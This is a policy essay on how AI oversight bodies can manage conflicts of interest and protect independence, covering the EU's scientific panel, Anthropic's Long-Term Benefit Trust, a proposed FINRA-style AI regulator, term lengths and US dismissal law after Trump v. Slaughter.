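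The Intergovernmental Personnel Act offers a public alternative. It lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits, and the agency can reimburse the home employer for some or all of the salary. A professor could spend two years testing models on her usual pay and pension, at the government's expense. She would still have to think about the colleagues and funders she was going back to, but nobody with a stake in her findings would be paying her. For an oversight body that cannot match an expert's salary on the normal pay scales, this seems a better first option than a waiver.

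In June 2023 Britain appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The government announced that he had agreed to measures to manage potential conflicts of interest. Like Sacks, he kept a private career, remaining a partner at the venture capital firm Plural. An outside career is easier to tolerate in a chair who has little decision-making power and a professional staff. Hogarth chaired a body that cannot forbid a release, and much of the work fell to salaried researchers who could notice if he tried to protect a company. Sacks, by contrast, advised directly on policies that could affect hundreds of firms in his portfolio.

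Whole organisations can also have conflicts of interest over their income. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, pays its staff salaries, so none of them needs a second employer. But METR itself needs an income, and AI developers are the obvious customers for its tests. Its policy is to take no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, and it relies on donations instead. This removes the temptation to please clients to keep their business, as credit-rating agencies and company auditors are often accused of doing.

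METR is not fully independent of developers, because companies have given it free access to their models and free computing credits. If a company withdrew the credits, METR could pay for computing with donors' money, though testing would become more expensive. It could not replace access to an unreleased model, which only the developer can grant.

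## Rules on shareholdings, disclosure and independent board members

An oversight body can respond in four ways when an office holder or candidate has an outside income or investment. From mildest to strictest, it can require her to disclose the interest, stand aside from decisions that affect it (recusal) or sell it (divestment), or it can refuse to appoint her (exclusion). None of these removes every reason she might have to favour a developer.

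### What each rule removes

Suppose an engineer on an advisory panel owns $500,000 of shares in a frontier developer and earns $100,000 a year as its consultant.

If she discloses both, a 10% rise in the share price still makes her $50,000 richer. But her colleagues can weigh her advice with that in mind, journalists can compare her record with her holdings, and the panel keeps all of her expertise.

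Under a recusal rule, an engineer on the panel keeps her shares and her contract but leaves the room when the panel discusses the developer concerned, and has no say in decisions that affect those interests. This suits a drug regulator, which deals with hundreds of companies, usually one at a time. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and if the panel spent most of its time on rules for all of them, she would have to sit out most of its work. Someone also has to decide which matters affect her interests, and if she decides this herself, the rule depends on her judgement where it is least reliable.

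An office holder who sells her shares in an AI company no longer has a stake in the share price, but she may still have friends there, a good opinion of the company and perhaps the hope of a job. She would have to end any consulting contract separately, and shares in a private company may have no ready buyer. If she sells $500,000 of shares and they later triple in value, she will have given up $1 million, so a candidate who expects this will treat a divestment rule as a large pay cut.

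Exclusion removes all of these influences, but the oversight body also loses the excluded person's knowledge. Exclusion also requires a definition of who is too conflicted to serve, and people just outside the definition may be nearly as conflicted as those inside it. For example, a ban on current employees would admit someone who resigned last week.

US federal law relies mainly on recusal, which officials can waive. The EU's scientific panel, Anthropic's trust and a proposed US regulator each combine the four rules differently.

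### Whether disclosure improves advice

The usual argument for disclosure is that people who know about a conflict can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students acting as estimators saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing each jar's value accurately. Students acting as advisers examined the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators. One group of advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate. Two other groups earned more when the estimators guessed high, but only one group's estimators knew this.

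Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a secret conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than the estimators who had no warning, while their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate because she expects the listener to discount what she says. She may also feel freer to mislead because she thinks she has given fair warning.

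Later experiments identified conditions in which disclosure does less harm or some good. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found that people came closer to discounting biased advice enough when they could see unbiased advice next to it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow her advice, because ignoring it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

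The most encouraging result comes from *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), which let advisers avoid conflicts of interest, unlike the earlier experiments. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict turned it down more often, and then gave better advice. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging people from acquiring conflicts than by helping anyone correct for them. This only works for interests a person can still avoid, such as a consulting contract for next year, and not for a contract she finished three years ago.

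These were one-off games between strangers. A member of an expert panel has a reputation to protect, and her colleagues can contradict her on the spot, much like the 2011 remedy. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard when a president relies on a single adviser.

### The EU's scientific panel

According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the EU appointed the 60 experts on its panel on 1 June 2026. Applications had closed eight and a half months earlier. The panel's rules combine all the tools except divestment.

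Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an expert may not have an employment or contractual relationship with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models "which could affect" her independence during her two-year renewable term. The quoted qualification is open to interpretation, but some such qualification is necessary, since anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with its provider. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) had stricter wording. It omitted the qualification and extended the ban to candidates from the day they applied.

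The disclosure rules cover much more. Candidates had to declare any jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts in the field over the past five years, research funding to themselves or their institution, patents, past expert testimony and the relevant interests of their spouses, children and parents. They also had to declare any current investment in a company with an interest in the panel's work if it was worth more than €10,000 or carried at least 5% of the votes. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints but takes technical steps to keep them out of search results.

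A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. Commission staff review each declaration, and if they find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the candidate or restrict what she does, for example by keeping her out of certain meetings, drafts or votes. The Commission may also dismiss a member who no longer meets the independence conditions.

This is a fairly strict system, and stricter than the UN panel's, but it has several gaps.

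The most obvious gap in the rules concerns shareholdings. The rules bar an expert who earns €5,000 from a developer for a short consultancy, if the contract could affect her independence, but they do not list a €500,000 shareholding as a bar. The Commission might well refuse to appoint the shareholder, but that would be at its discretion, and the guidance for applicants does not list selling the shares as a possible remedy. Small holdings can fall outside the rules entirely. Someone with €9,000 in each of five developers has €45,000 invested in companies that would gain from lenient regulation, yet none of the five holdings reaches the threshold.

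The rules also do not bar an expert whose university laboratory depends on a developer's grant, as long as she has no contract of her own with a developer, but she must declare the grant. The European Commission describes most of the panel's members as academics, so such grants are likely to matter more often than shareholdings.

The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research centre, has to publish declarations and most opinions, but the regulation does not require it to publish its decisions about conflicts. A journalist could find out that a member owns shares in a developer, but not whether she stood aside when the panel discussed that company.

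Recusals make it harder for the panel to use its most important power, which is to alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The Office must process a "qualified alert" within two weeks. Issuing one takes a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 of 60. If ten members recuse themselves, the regulation, read literally, still requires 31 votes, or 62% of the remaining 50. Each recusal therefore has the same effect as a vote against the alert. The panel could ask for a count based only on eligible members, but it is unclear whether its rules of procedure could set a lower threshold than the regulation does.

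Pay creates a different kind of dependence. Members receive a fee only when the Commission appoints them as rapporteur (lead author) or contributor for a task that the AI Office has requested. The Commission normally appoints one rapporteur and up to two contributors per task. Members may also start work on an alert on their own initiative, but the pay clause does not cover this, so an expert who investigates a model that the Office has overlooked is not paid for it.

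Members may still look for risks, since people who join such a panel presumably care about them, but their time is scarce. The AI Office could pay a flat daily fee for preparing alerts, up to an annual limit. It should pay whether or not the panel adopts the alert, because a fee for each adopted alert would reward members for reporting risks that don't exist.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted a much stricter panel. In its letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest and should avoid them altogether. The letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency, who held that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

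The letter's strongest argument is legal. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a decision refusing to license a medicine, because an expert involved in the assessment had worked on a rival product. A developer facing a fine could look for a similar flaw in the panel's advice. The Commission might then lose the whole case because of one conflicted expert, even if her vote had made no difference.

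Europe may not have 60 suitable experts without any ties. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which ICCL cites, examined computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding was known had received money from large technology companies. ICCL replies that European governments also fund excellent academics, and that conflicted experts could instead join the AI Act's advisory forum, where industry has seats anyway. A reasonable compromise would bar anyone who currently holds shares in a frontier developer or receives grants from one, and handle older ties through disclosure and recusal.

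### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has applied exclusion to the people who choose its directors by setting up a trust with a special class of shares, which carries votes for directors but no right to any profit. It reasoned that directors have strong reasons to put stockholders first, because under ordinary company law stockholders elect, remove and can sue them. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may let its directors weigh the public interest against profit, but that legal form does not make them answer to anyone who cares about the public interest.

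The trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic, and they serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then, Anthropic has described new trustees as chosen by the existing ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The company therefore has a role in choosing the people who elect most of its board.

Conflicts of interest can arise from other work as well as from shareholdings. Two of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust left within a year for reasons of this kind. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left the following April to join the US AI Safety Institute, which would be testing Anthropic's models.

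Anthropic's 2023 announcement does not mention whether trustees are paid. The trust agreement might, but it isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026). Pay matters because a ban on owning shares does not cover fees. Trustees who received a large annual fee from Anthropic would gain nothing from a higher share price, but they could lose that income by falling out with the company or with the colleagues who re-elect them. If trustees are unpaid, their other jobs may have links to the industry.

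Charitable donations could give trustees an indirect financial interest in Anthropic. Its employees have pledged shares to charity, and most of the first trustees ran charities or non-profit organisations. A trustee who owns no shares could still hope that her organisation will receive some of those shares, which would be worth more if Anthropic did well. There is no evidence that this has influenced anyone, but the trust's rule on financial stakes would be clearer if Anthropic published how it treats such donations.

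The trust's power has grown in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, which was to rise to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. By October 2026, however, loops reported that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three trust appointees among six sitting directors, and because the chief executive could break a tie, the trust's appointees could lose a vote they might have won with the seat filled.

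Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. A single share held on behalf of its seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no vote on the directors whom the trust elects. The trust can also remove those directors, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to replace directors until a majority agreed to the dismissal.

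In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Thezvi expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

The original design had an override too. In 2023 Anthropic explained that sufficiently large majorities of stockholders could change the trust without its trustees' consent, because the arrangement was an experiment that might turn out to be a mistake. The company set higher thresholds for later stages, when it expected to have more experience and more at stake. This is a fair reason for some kind of override, since five people who elect one another and are accountable to nobody could also go wrong. But the override lets people with a large financial interest in Anthropic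 remove the only body in its structure that is supposed to have no such interest. Anthropic answers in the prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Since going public, Anthropic has counted as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the independent trust controls most of its board seats. It therefore does not need an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, notes that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

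It is uncertain whether the trust would use its power in a crisis. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares it with OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The independent directors among them held no shares in the company, which left them free to act against its investors' wishes but gave them no way to keep its staff. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if employees with valuable shares sided with the founders.

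### A regulator modelled on FINRA

The proposals for an American regulator rely more on who sits on the board than on what board members own. Thomas suggested an AI version of FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June and Demis Hassabis followed in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

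The body remains a proposal in late 2026. The White House review is the last concrete step on record, and the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, can't fill this role. Thomas thinks the president could sponsor a voluntary version under existing law, but that binding rules and compulsory membership would need an act of Congress.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas would keep a similar margin of two or three, and counts a governor as independent if she has no material business relationship with a member company. If one of the 12 public governors came to side with the industry, the board would split 11 to 11, and if two did, the industry would win 12 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues call this danger "composition drift". It could begin with one public governor joining a company's advisory board and another starting a consultancy.

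A definition of independence based on business relationships would also miss social ties that can compromise it. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoung Hwang and Seoyoung Kim examined the boards of 100 large American companies. By the usual financial tests, 87% of the boards were independent. The share fell to 62% when they also counted social ties to the chief executive, such as having attended the same university or served in the same branch of the military. Boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives significantly less. AI research is a small field in which many people have studied or worked together, so an AI regulator would probably do worse on a similar count.

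The regulator could slow the drift by requiring public governors to renew their declarations every year and removing anyone who had acquired a disqualifying connection. A bigger public majority would also help. With 15 public and 7 industry governors, four of the public ones would have to change sides to produce a tied vote.

Thomas's method of choosing governors might make the problem worse. A candidate would need the support of most of the industry governors and most of the independent ones, to ensure that everyone respected her. This would keep out cranks, but it would also let developers block the governors who are meant to outvote them. Developers could hold out for candidates who already agreed with them, as drug companies may do when they choose their advisory boards, and would then have no need to offer a governor money.

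The other main dispute is over funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded regulator with credit-rating agencies, which earned fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company unhappy with its rating could switch to another agency, while a developer could not choose a more lenient regulator if membership were compulsory. Thomas also proposes collecting the money from firms that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share, and having Congress set upper and lower limits.

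Nguyen and colleagues would go further and fund the standards that define a safe model only with money from outside the industry. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but organisations with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the tests. This arrangement would need steady funding from a government or charity, and Thomas doubts that Congress would provide it.

Most of the money would go on salaries. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year, 100 engineers would cost $100 million, ten times CAISI's annual budget. Such pay would remove the need for second incomes, and a regulator offering it could more easily justify requiring recruits to sell their shares. Thomas does not discuss shareholdings, but an engineer who has spent five years at a frontier developer might arrive with shares worth far more than her new salary.

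His plan is weaker on how to keep expertise up to date. Member companies would lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules, much as American manufacturers once lent executives to the agencies planning war production. An engineer on loan would keep her company salary and shares while drafting rules for her own employer. Recusal could not help, because every rule would affect the company, and disclosure could not help either, because everyone would already know about the conflict. The full-time staff could instead take evidence from company engineers and write the drafts themselves.

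## Length of term, reappointment and dismissal

An office holder with no shares and no outside clients can still come under pressure, because she may want to keep her post. How strong this pressure is depends on her term of office. If the term is renewable, she has a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. Unless a rule protects her from dismissal, she can also be removed before the term ends. The length of the term also determines how long she has to learn the job and use what she learns.

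The length of a term is a poor guide to job security by itself. An adviser on a two-year renewable term may stay for ten years, but she could lose her seat at any of four renewals without being dismissed. An official with a single ten-year term faces no renewals, but could be removed at any time if the post has no protection against dismissal.

### Time to learn and to use what one learns

The best evidence on length of term comes from a natural experiment in Argentina. When the country returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected the whole lower house at once. The constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years, so the deputies drew lots for two-year or four-year terms. The Senate did something similar in 2001, with terms of two, four and six years.

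Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) used both lotteries in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*. The lotteries covered 254 deputies and 71 senators in total, according to J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*. Because chance decided the terms, legislators with long terms should have been no more diligent to begin with than those with short ones. The economists compared the two groups on measures such as attendance and the number of bills introduced.

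The legislators with longer terms worked harder, even though those with short terms had to face the voters sooner. Dal Bó and Rossi found that time spent campaigning did not explain the difference. They attribute it to what they call investment payback: much legislative effort brings benefits only after some years, and a legislator who expects to be gone by then has less reason to make that effort.

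Titiunik (2016) found similar results in three American state senates that also assign some terms at random. Senators with two-year terms abstained more often and introduced fewer bills than those with four-year terms, and they did not seem more responsive to their constituents.

Contract length also affects whether evaluators at a testing institute have reason to build tools that save work later. Suppose an evaluator could spend four months building a tool that would then save her team one month of work for every three months of use. On a one-year contract, she would see it used for eight months, saving less than three months of work, so she would do better not to build it. On a three-year contract, she would see it used for 32 months, saving almost eleven months of work. She might build the tool anyway for her successors, but a manager who wanted results before her contract ended might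 not let her.

The usual objection to long terms in AI oversight is that knowledge of AI quickly goes out of date. The Associated Press noted in a November report, carried by ABC News, that developers now deploy many models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. An evaluator who learned the job on the chatbots of 2023 has had to relearn much of it.

Rapid change weakens the argument that longer terms give evaluators more time to benefit from the tools they build. If the evaluator's tool became obsolete after a year of use, it would save only the four months of work it took to build, so it would not be worthwhile even with a lifetime appointment. But some of what she learns stays useful for longer, such as how to tell a real safety improvement from one that works only on the test, how developers respond to bad news, and which findings ministers can act on. A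 newcomer from industry may know more about the latest models but less about these things.

Ending a term early does not guarantee fresher knowledge, because a full-time evaluator with access to unreleased models may be more up to date than the professor who replaces her. An institute worried that its staff's skills will become outdated could give them several weeks a year for research and training, which costs less than replacing them.

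None of these studies involves appointed experts, and a legislator's effort is easier to measure than an evaluator's. The studies also compare two-year terms with terms of four or six years, so they are better evidence against two-year appointments than in favour of twenty-year ones.

### Whom an office holder has to please

The European Court of Human Rights has one judge for each member state, who always sits on the important cases against that state. Judges used to serve renewable six-year terms, and a state's government could influence whether its judge was reappointed because it drew up the list of candidates. In June 2010, a reform replaced the renewable terms with single nine-year terms.

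Stiansen (2022), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, compared judges' votes before and after reappointment ended. Afterwards, judges were significantly less inclined to favour the states that had nominated them. This matters because a government may also get friendly votes by nominating people who already agree with it, which a ban on reappointment would not prevent. The reform extended the terms of judges who were already serving, so incentives changed without new appointments.

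Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy's *Judicial independence and impartiality* found that judges on non-renewable terms also wrote more opinions, with more criticising the appointing state and fewer defending it. The judges also gave their states more guidance on how to put violations right. So security did not make them idle. But the reform that ended reappointment also lengthened terms by half, and the payback argument would also predict more work from judges with longer terms. That argument does not so easily explain why they became more critical of their own governments.

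One argument for renewable terms is that they let a body keep good people. *Shaping the bench*, by Hermansen and Naurin, examines reappointments to the EU's Court of Justice, where judges serve renewable six-year terms. It finds that governments considered both ideology and impact. Judges with more impact were more likely to stay on if the court gave out its influential positions selectively and openly, since governments could then see who was doing important work. A renewable term can therefore reward effort. But judges also lost their seats over ideology, even though secret voting should in theory hide their views from their governments.

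How much reappointment matters to an office holder depends on what she would lose without it. For each year she would have served, she loses *w* + *m* − *v* from the acceptance condition, where *w* is her salary, *m* is the money value of her motivation and *v* is what she could earn elsewhere. An engineer with a salary of $150,000, motivation worth $870,000 and an outside option of $1 million would be only $20,000 a year worse off without her post. A colleague with the same salary, motivation worth $20,000 and an outside option of $100,000 would be $70,000 a year worse off, so she has more reason to keep her superiors happy.

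If the body raised both salaries to $300,000, the annual losses would grow to $170,000 and $220,000. Better pay helps a body recruit, but it also gives office holders more to lose by displeasing whoever renews their terms. A government that pays well should therefore take more care over who decides on reappointment.

Members of the EU's scientific panel on AI serve 24-month terms, which the Commission can renew. A member whose term ended in three months might hesitate to issue an alert about a model that the Commission's AI Office had just judged safe. But she would be under much less pressure than a Strasbourg judge was before 2010, because she would lose a part-time seat and occasional fees rather than a full-time job, and because the Commission is not a defendant in the matters she assesses. If the Commission wants tough advice, the prospect of renewal could even encourage her to give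 it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is in some ways closer to the old Strasbourg court. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants to stay for five years has to be re-elected by her fellow trustees four times. If Anthropic has a say in re-elections, as it does in the choice of new trustees, a trustee who backs a director the company finds awkward gives it a reason to want her replaced. A single term of four or five years would remove that pressure and give her time to learn how the company works. The trust would then need a way to dismiss a trustee who did the job badly or acquired a conflict of interest, because it could no longer wait for her year to end.

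Even a single term does not free her from everyone, since she may need another job afterwards.

### Time limits on EU contracts

Most of the staff the EU AI Office is recruiting from outside will have one-year contracts, renewable up to a total of six years. Six years is the legal maximum for contract staff who do this type of work in the Commission's own departments. The Commission also limits total time in temporary posts to seven years in any twelve, so moving someone to a different kind of temporary contract adds at most one year.

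Under such a contract, an evaluator has to prove herself in her first year to the managers who will decide whether to extend it, and she has little reason to start long projects. In her sixth year she has to look for another job, however good she is. If the office hired 40 people in 2027 and all of them stayed as long as they could, it would lose them all in 2033.

The middle years of a contract suit an evaluator's work better than the first or last. If the Commission extended a one-year contract once, to six years, the evaluator would have five years without another renewal. Five one-year extensions would last as long, but her job would depend on her managers' opinion five times instead of once. The office should therefore prefer long extensions wherever its budget allows.

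An evaluator can stay past the limit by passing a competition to become a permanent official. She may then remain until retirement, and the EU can dismiss her only on grounds set out in its staff rules. But if she does badly on the competition's reasoning tests, the office could lose someone who has spent six years learning to examine frontier models.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

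American law used to let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president may dismiss executive officers without the Senate's consent. It made an exception nine years later in a case about William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed Humphrey because they disagreed about policy, but by law a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

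In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the commission did not exercise executive power, because its work resembled that of a court or a legislature. For the next 90 years, Congress relied on this decision when it gave agency heads fixed terms and protection against dismissal. The Court refused to extend the protection to some newer arrangements, such as a consumer finance agency with a single director, but left it in place for the older commissions.

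In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, saying that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed those decisions by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on 29 June 2026. The Court held that the president must be able to dismiss FTC members at will because the agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and brings cases. It overruled any part of *Humphrey's Executor* that still conflicted with this holding.

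The majority argued mainly that voters can hold a president responsible for how his officials use their power only if he can remove them. It also doubted that officials protected from removal are independent, since they may become more deferential to Congress. The three dissenters replied that *Humphrey's Executor* was settled law. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they warned that the president could now dismiss the heads of many other agencies without cause. Their list includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, perhaps the closest existing model for an agency that licenses a dangerous technology.

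The ruling has one clear exception, for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted five to four to reject the government's request for a stay that would have let the president remove a Federal Reserve governor while her case continued. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) explains that the exception rests on the long tradition of independent national banks and may be unique. An AI regulator has no such tradition to rely on. The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of certain specialised courts from removal, or exactly which offices involve no executive power.

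A written term would now be of limited use at a US agency with binding powers over frontier developers. FTC commissioners have staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026), but these rules did not protect Commissioner Slaughter from dismissal. A term still sets a date after which the president must decide whether to keep someone, and the Senate must still confirm a replacement. However, a regulator about to fine a well-connected developer could not rely on keeping their job.

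A body that only tests models and publishes the results has a better chance of keeping its head's protection from dismissal, because it arguably exercises no executive power. Congress could put such a body in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The head of that office serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. Like the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a congressional testing institute could not give developers orders. Its main difficulty would be getting access to unreleased models.

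### A private board and staggered terms

Thomas accepts that the president will control any federal agency supervising AI, so he proposes an independent private regulator modelled on FINRA instead. Members of its nonprofit board would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board, not the president, could remove them.

Private status may not be enough to protect board members from dismissal. In 2002 Congress set up a board to oversee company auditors as a private nonprofit corporation, whose members the Securities and Exchange Commission appointed and could dismiss only for good cause. In a 2010 Supreme Court case, both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court struck down the restriction on dismissal. FINRA's board is better protected because the government does not appoint it. Thomas's proposed board would fall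 in between. He suggests that Congress could name the first independent governors or leave the choice to a committee that includes political representatives, and he would let the supervising agency veto later candidates. A larger government role in choosing the board would make it easier to argue that the board is part of the government.

The president would also keep some indirect influence through the supervising agency, which would have to approve the body's rules and budget and could write rules of its own if the body failed to respond adequately to a request. A president who could not dismiss the board could therefore still tell the agency to reject its work. Thomas would limit this influence by requiring the agency to give reasons for its decisions and letting courts review disputes. These safeguards would help by slowing down a hostile president and making him explain himself, but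 the body would still have less independence than the FTC had before 2025.

Letting a board dismiss its own members is also risky, because a majority could expel a member for being difficult. It would be safer to allow dismissal only for listed reasons, such as an undeclared conflict of interest, and only by a vote of at least two-thirds.

Staggered terms end on different dates, so that nobody can replace the whole board at once. If a board's terms last *T* years and end at regular intervals, then the share of seats that fall vacant during a four-year presidential term is

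4 / *T*

for any *T* of at least four years.

| Length of term | Share of seats falling vacant in four years |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% |
| 7 years (Federal Trade Commission) | 57% |
| 8 years | 50% |
| 14 years (Federal Reserve governors) | 29% |

A president who filled every vacancy on a board with five-year terms would choose four-fifths of its members before the next election, without dismissing anyone. To keep that share below half, terms would have to be longer than eight years. Thomas's minimum of just over four years ensures only that a few governors stay on from one presidency to the next. This is less of a problem for his board than for a federal commission, because the president would not choose the governors. Terms of nine or ten years might still be worthwhile, particularly if nobody could serve twice.

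Staggering also preserves experience. On both the UN's AI panel and the EU's, all the terms end together. If either body replaced most of its members at once, the newcomers would have few colleagues to learn from. Argentina's solution would work here too. The UN could draw lots among the next 40 members, giving some one year, some two and the rest three, and appoint everyone after them for three years. Judging by Dal Bó and Rossi's evidence, the members who drew one year would probably put in less effort, but the lots would be drawn only once.

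### CAISI's directors in 2026

CAISI had no fixed term for its director even before *Slaughter*. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose as director Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was out within days. Officials asked him to resign over his time at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account summarised by MeriTalk. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes no reason from the department beyond a decision to move in a different direction. It reports that the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining.

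The two accounts are compatible, since the department did not deny that Anthropic was the reason. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. An administration could reasonably worry about a director who had just left one of the companies he would be testing, but it could have required him to sell any shares and stand aside from tests of Anthropic's models for a year or two. If the objection was to Anthropic in particular, rather than to developers in general, other candidates will learn that their job depends on their former employer's relations with the president.

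Fall resigned in July, three months after he started. A Commerce Department official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. When the department announced the appointment in April, its spokesman called Fall the centre's next director. The statement Mitchell quotes does not mention a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on 30 June, took over as acting director while continuing to run the institute. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

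It had still not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press revealed the White House's request for informal reports. Staff had left, and members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre no longer published its findings on particular models. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the changes of director. The White House could have sought closer control of the centre even under a director in his third year, and a new director might have stopped publication for his own reasons. But a director with a secure term could more easily have refused an informal instruction, or at least asked for it in writing. An acting director who also runs a much larger institute has less time for such arguments. A director who expects to leave in three months has little reason to begin a testing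 programme that will take a year. Developers who share unreleased models voluntarily have also had to deal with a new person each time the director changed.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of its parent institute, MeriTalk reports. This would make the centre harder to abolish but wouldn't by itself give its director any job security. Congress could add a fixed term and require the Commerce Department to explain any early dismissal publicly. *Slaughter* concerned the heads of an agency, and it is unsettled how far its reasoning extends to lower-ranking officials. But a duty to give reasons restricts the president much less than a ban on dismissal would.

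### The 120-day task force

The Super Intelligence Force has a shorter planned life than almost any other oversight body. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If the period began with the announcement on 4 October 2026, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

The Force's leaders all have other demanding jobs. The chair, Jay Clayton, is director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They do not depend on the Force for a living, so they have no financial reason to prolong its work or to please anyone to get a second term. But they also owe their main jobs to the president. Since *Slaughter*, this has been as true of Ferguson as of the others,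 although the FTC was once the leading example of an independent agency.

Four months is enough time to collect what federal agencies already know. The charter also covers whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to media accounts cited by Hindustan Times. Officials with other jobs can answer such a question if they have capable staff, and they are well placed to act on the answer in their own departments. They have not been asked to build a testing programme, and could not do so in four months. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would leave risk management mainly to the industry. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

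An attorney general's memorandum of 13 October, made public on 5 November, created a Justice Department task force to coordinate legal cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with the Force, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. In mid-November, ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* still named Clayton as the Force's leader.

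The charter allows the president to extend the Force beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to an agency, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. A transfer would at least give the work to people who do it full-time. If he does neither, no one will have the main job of following up on the report.

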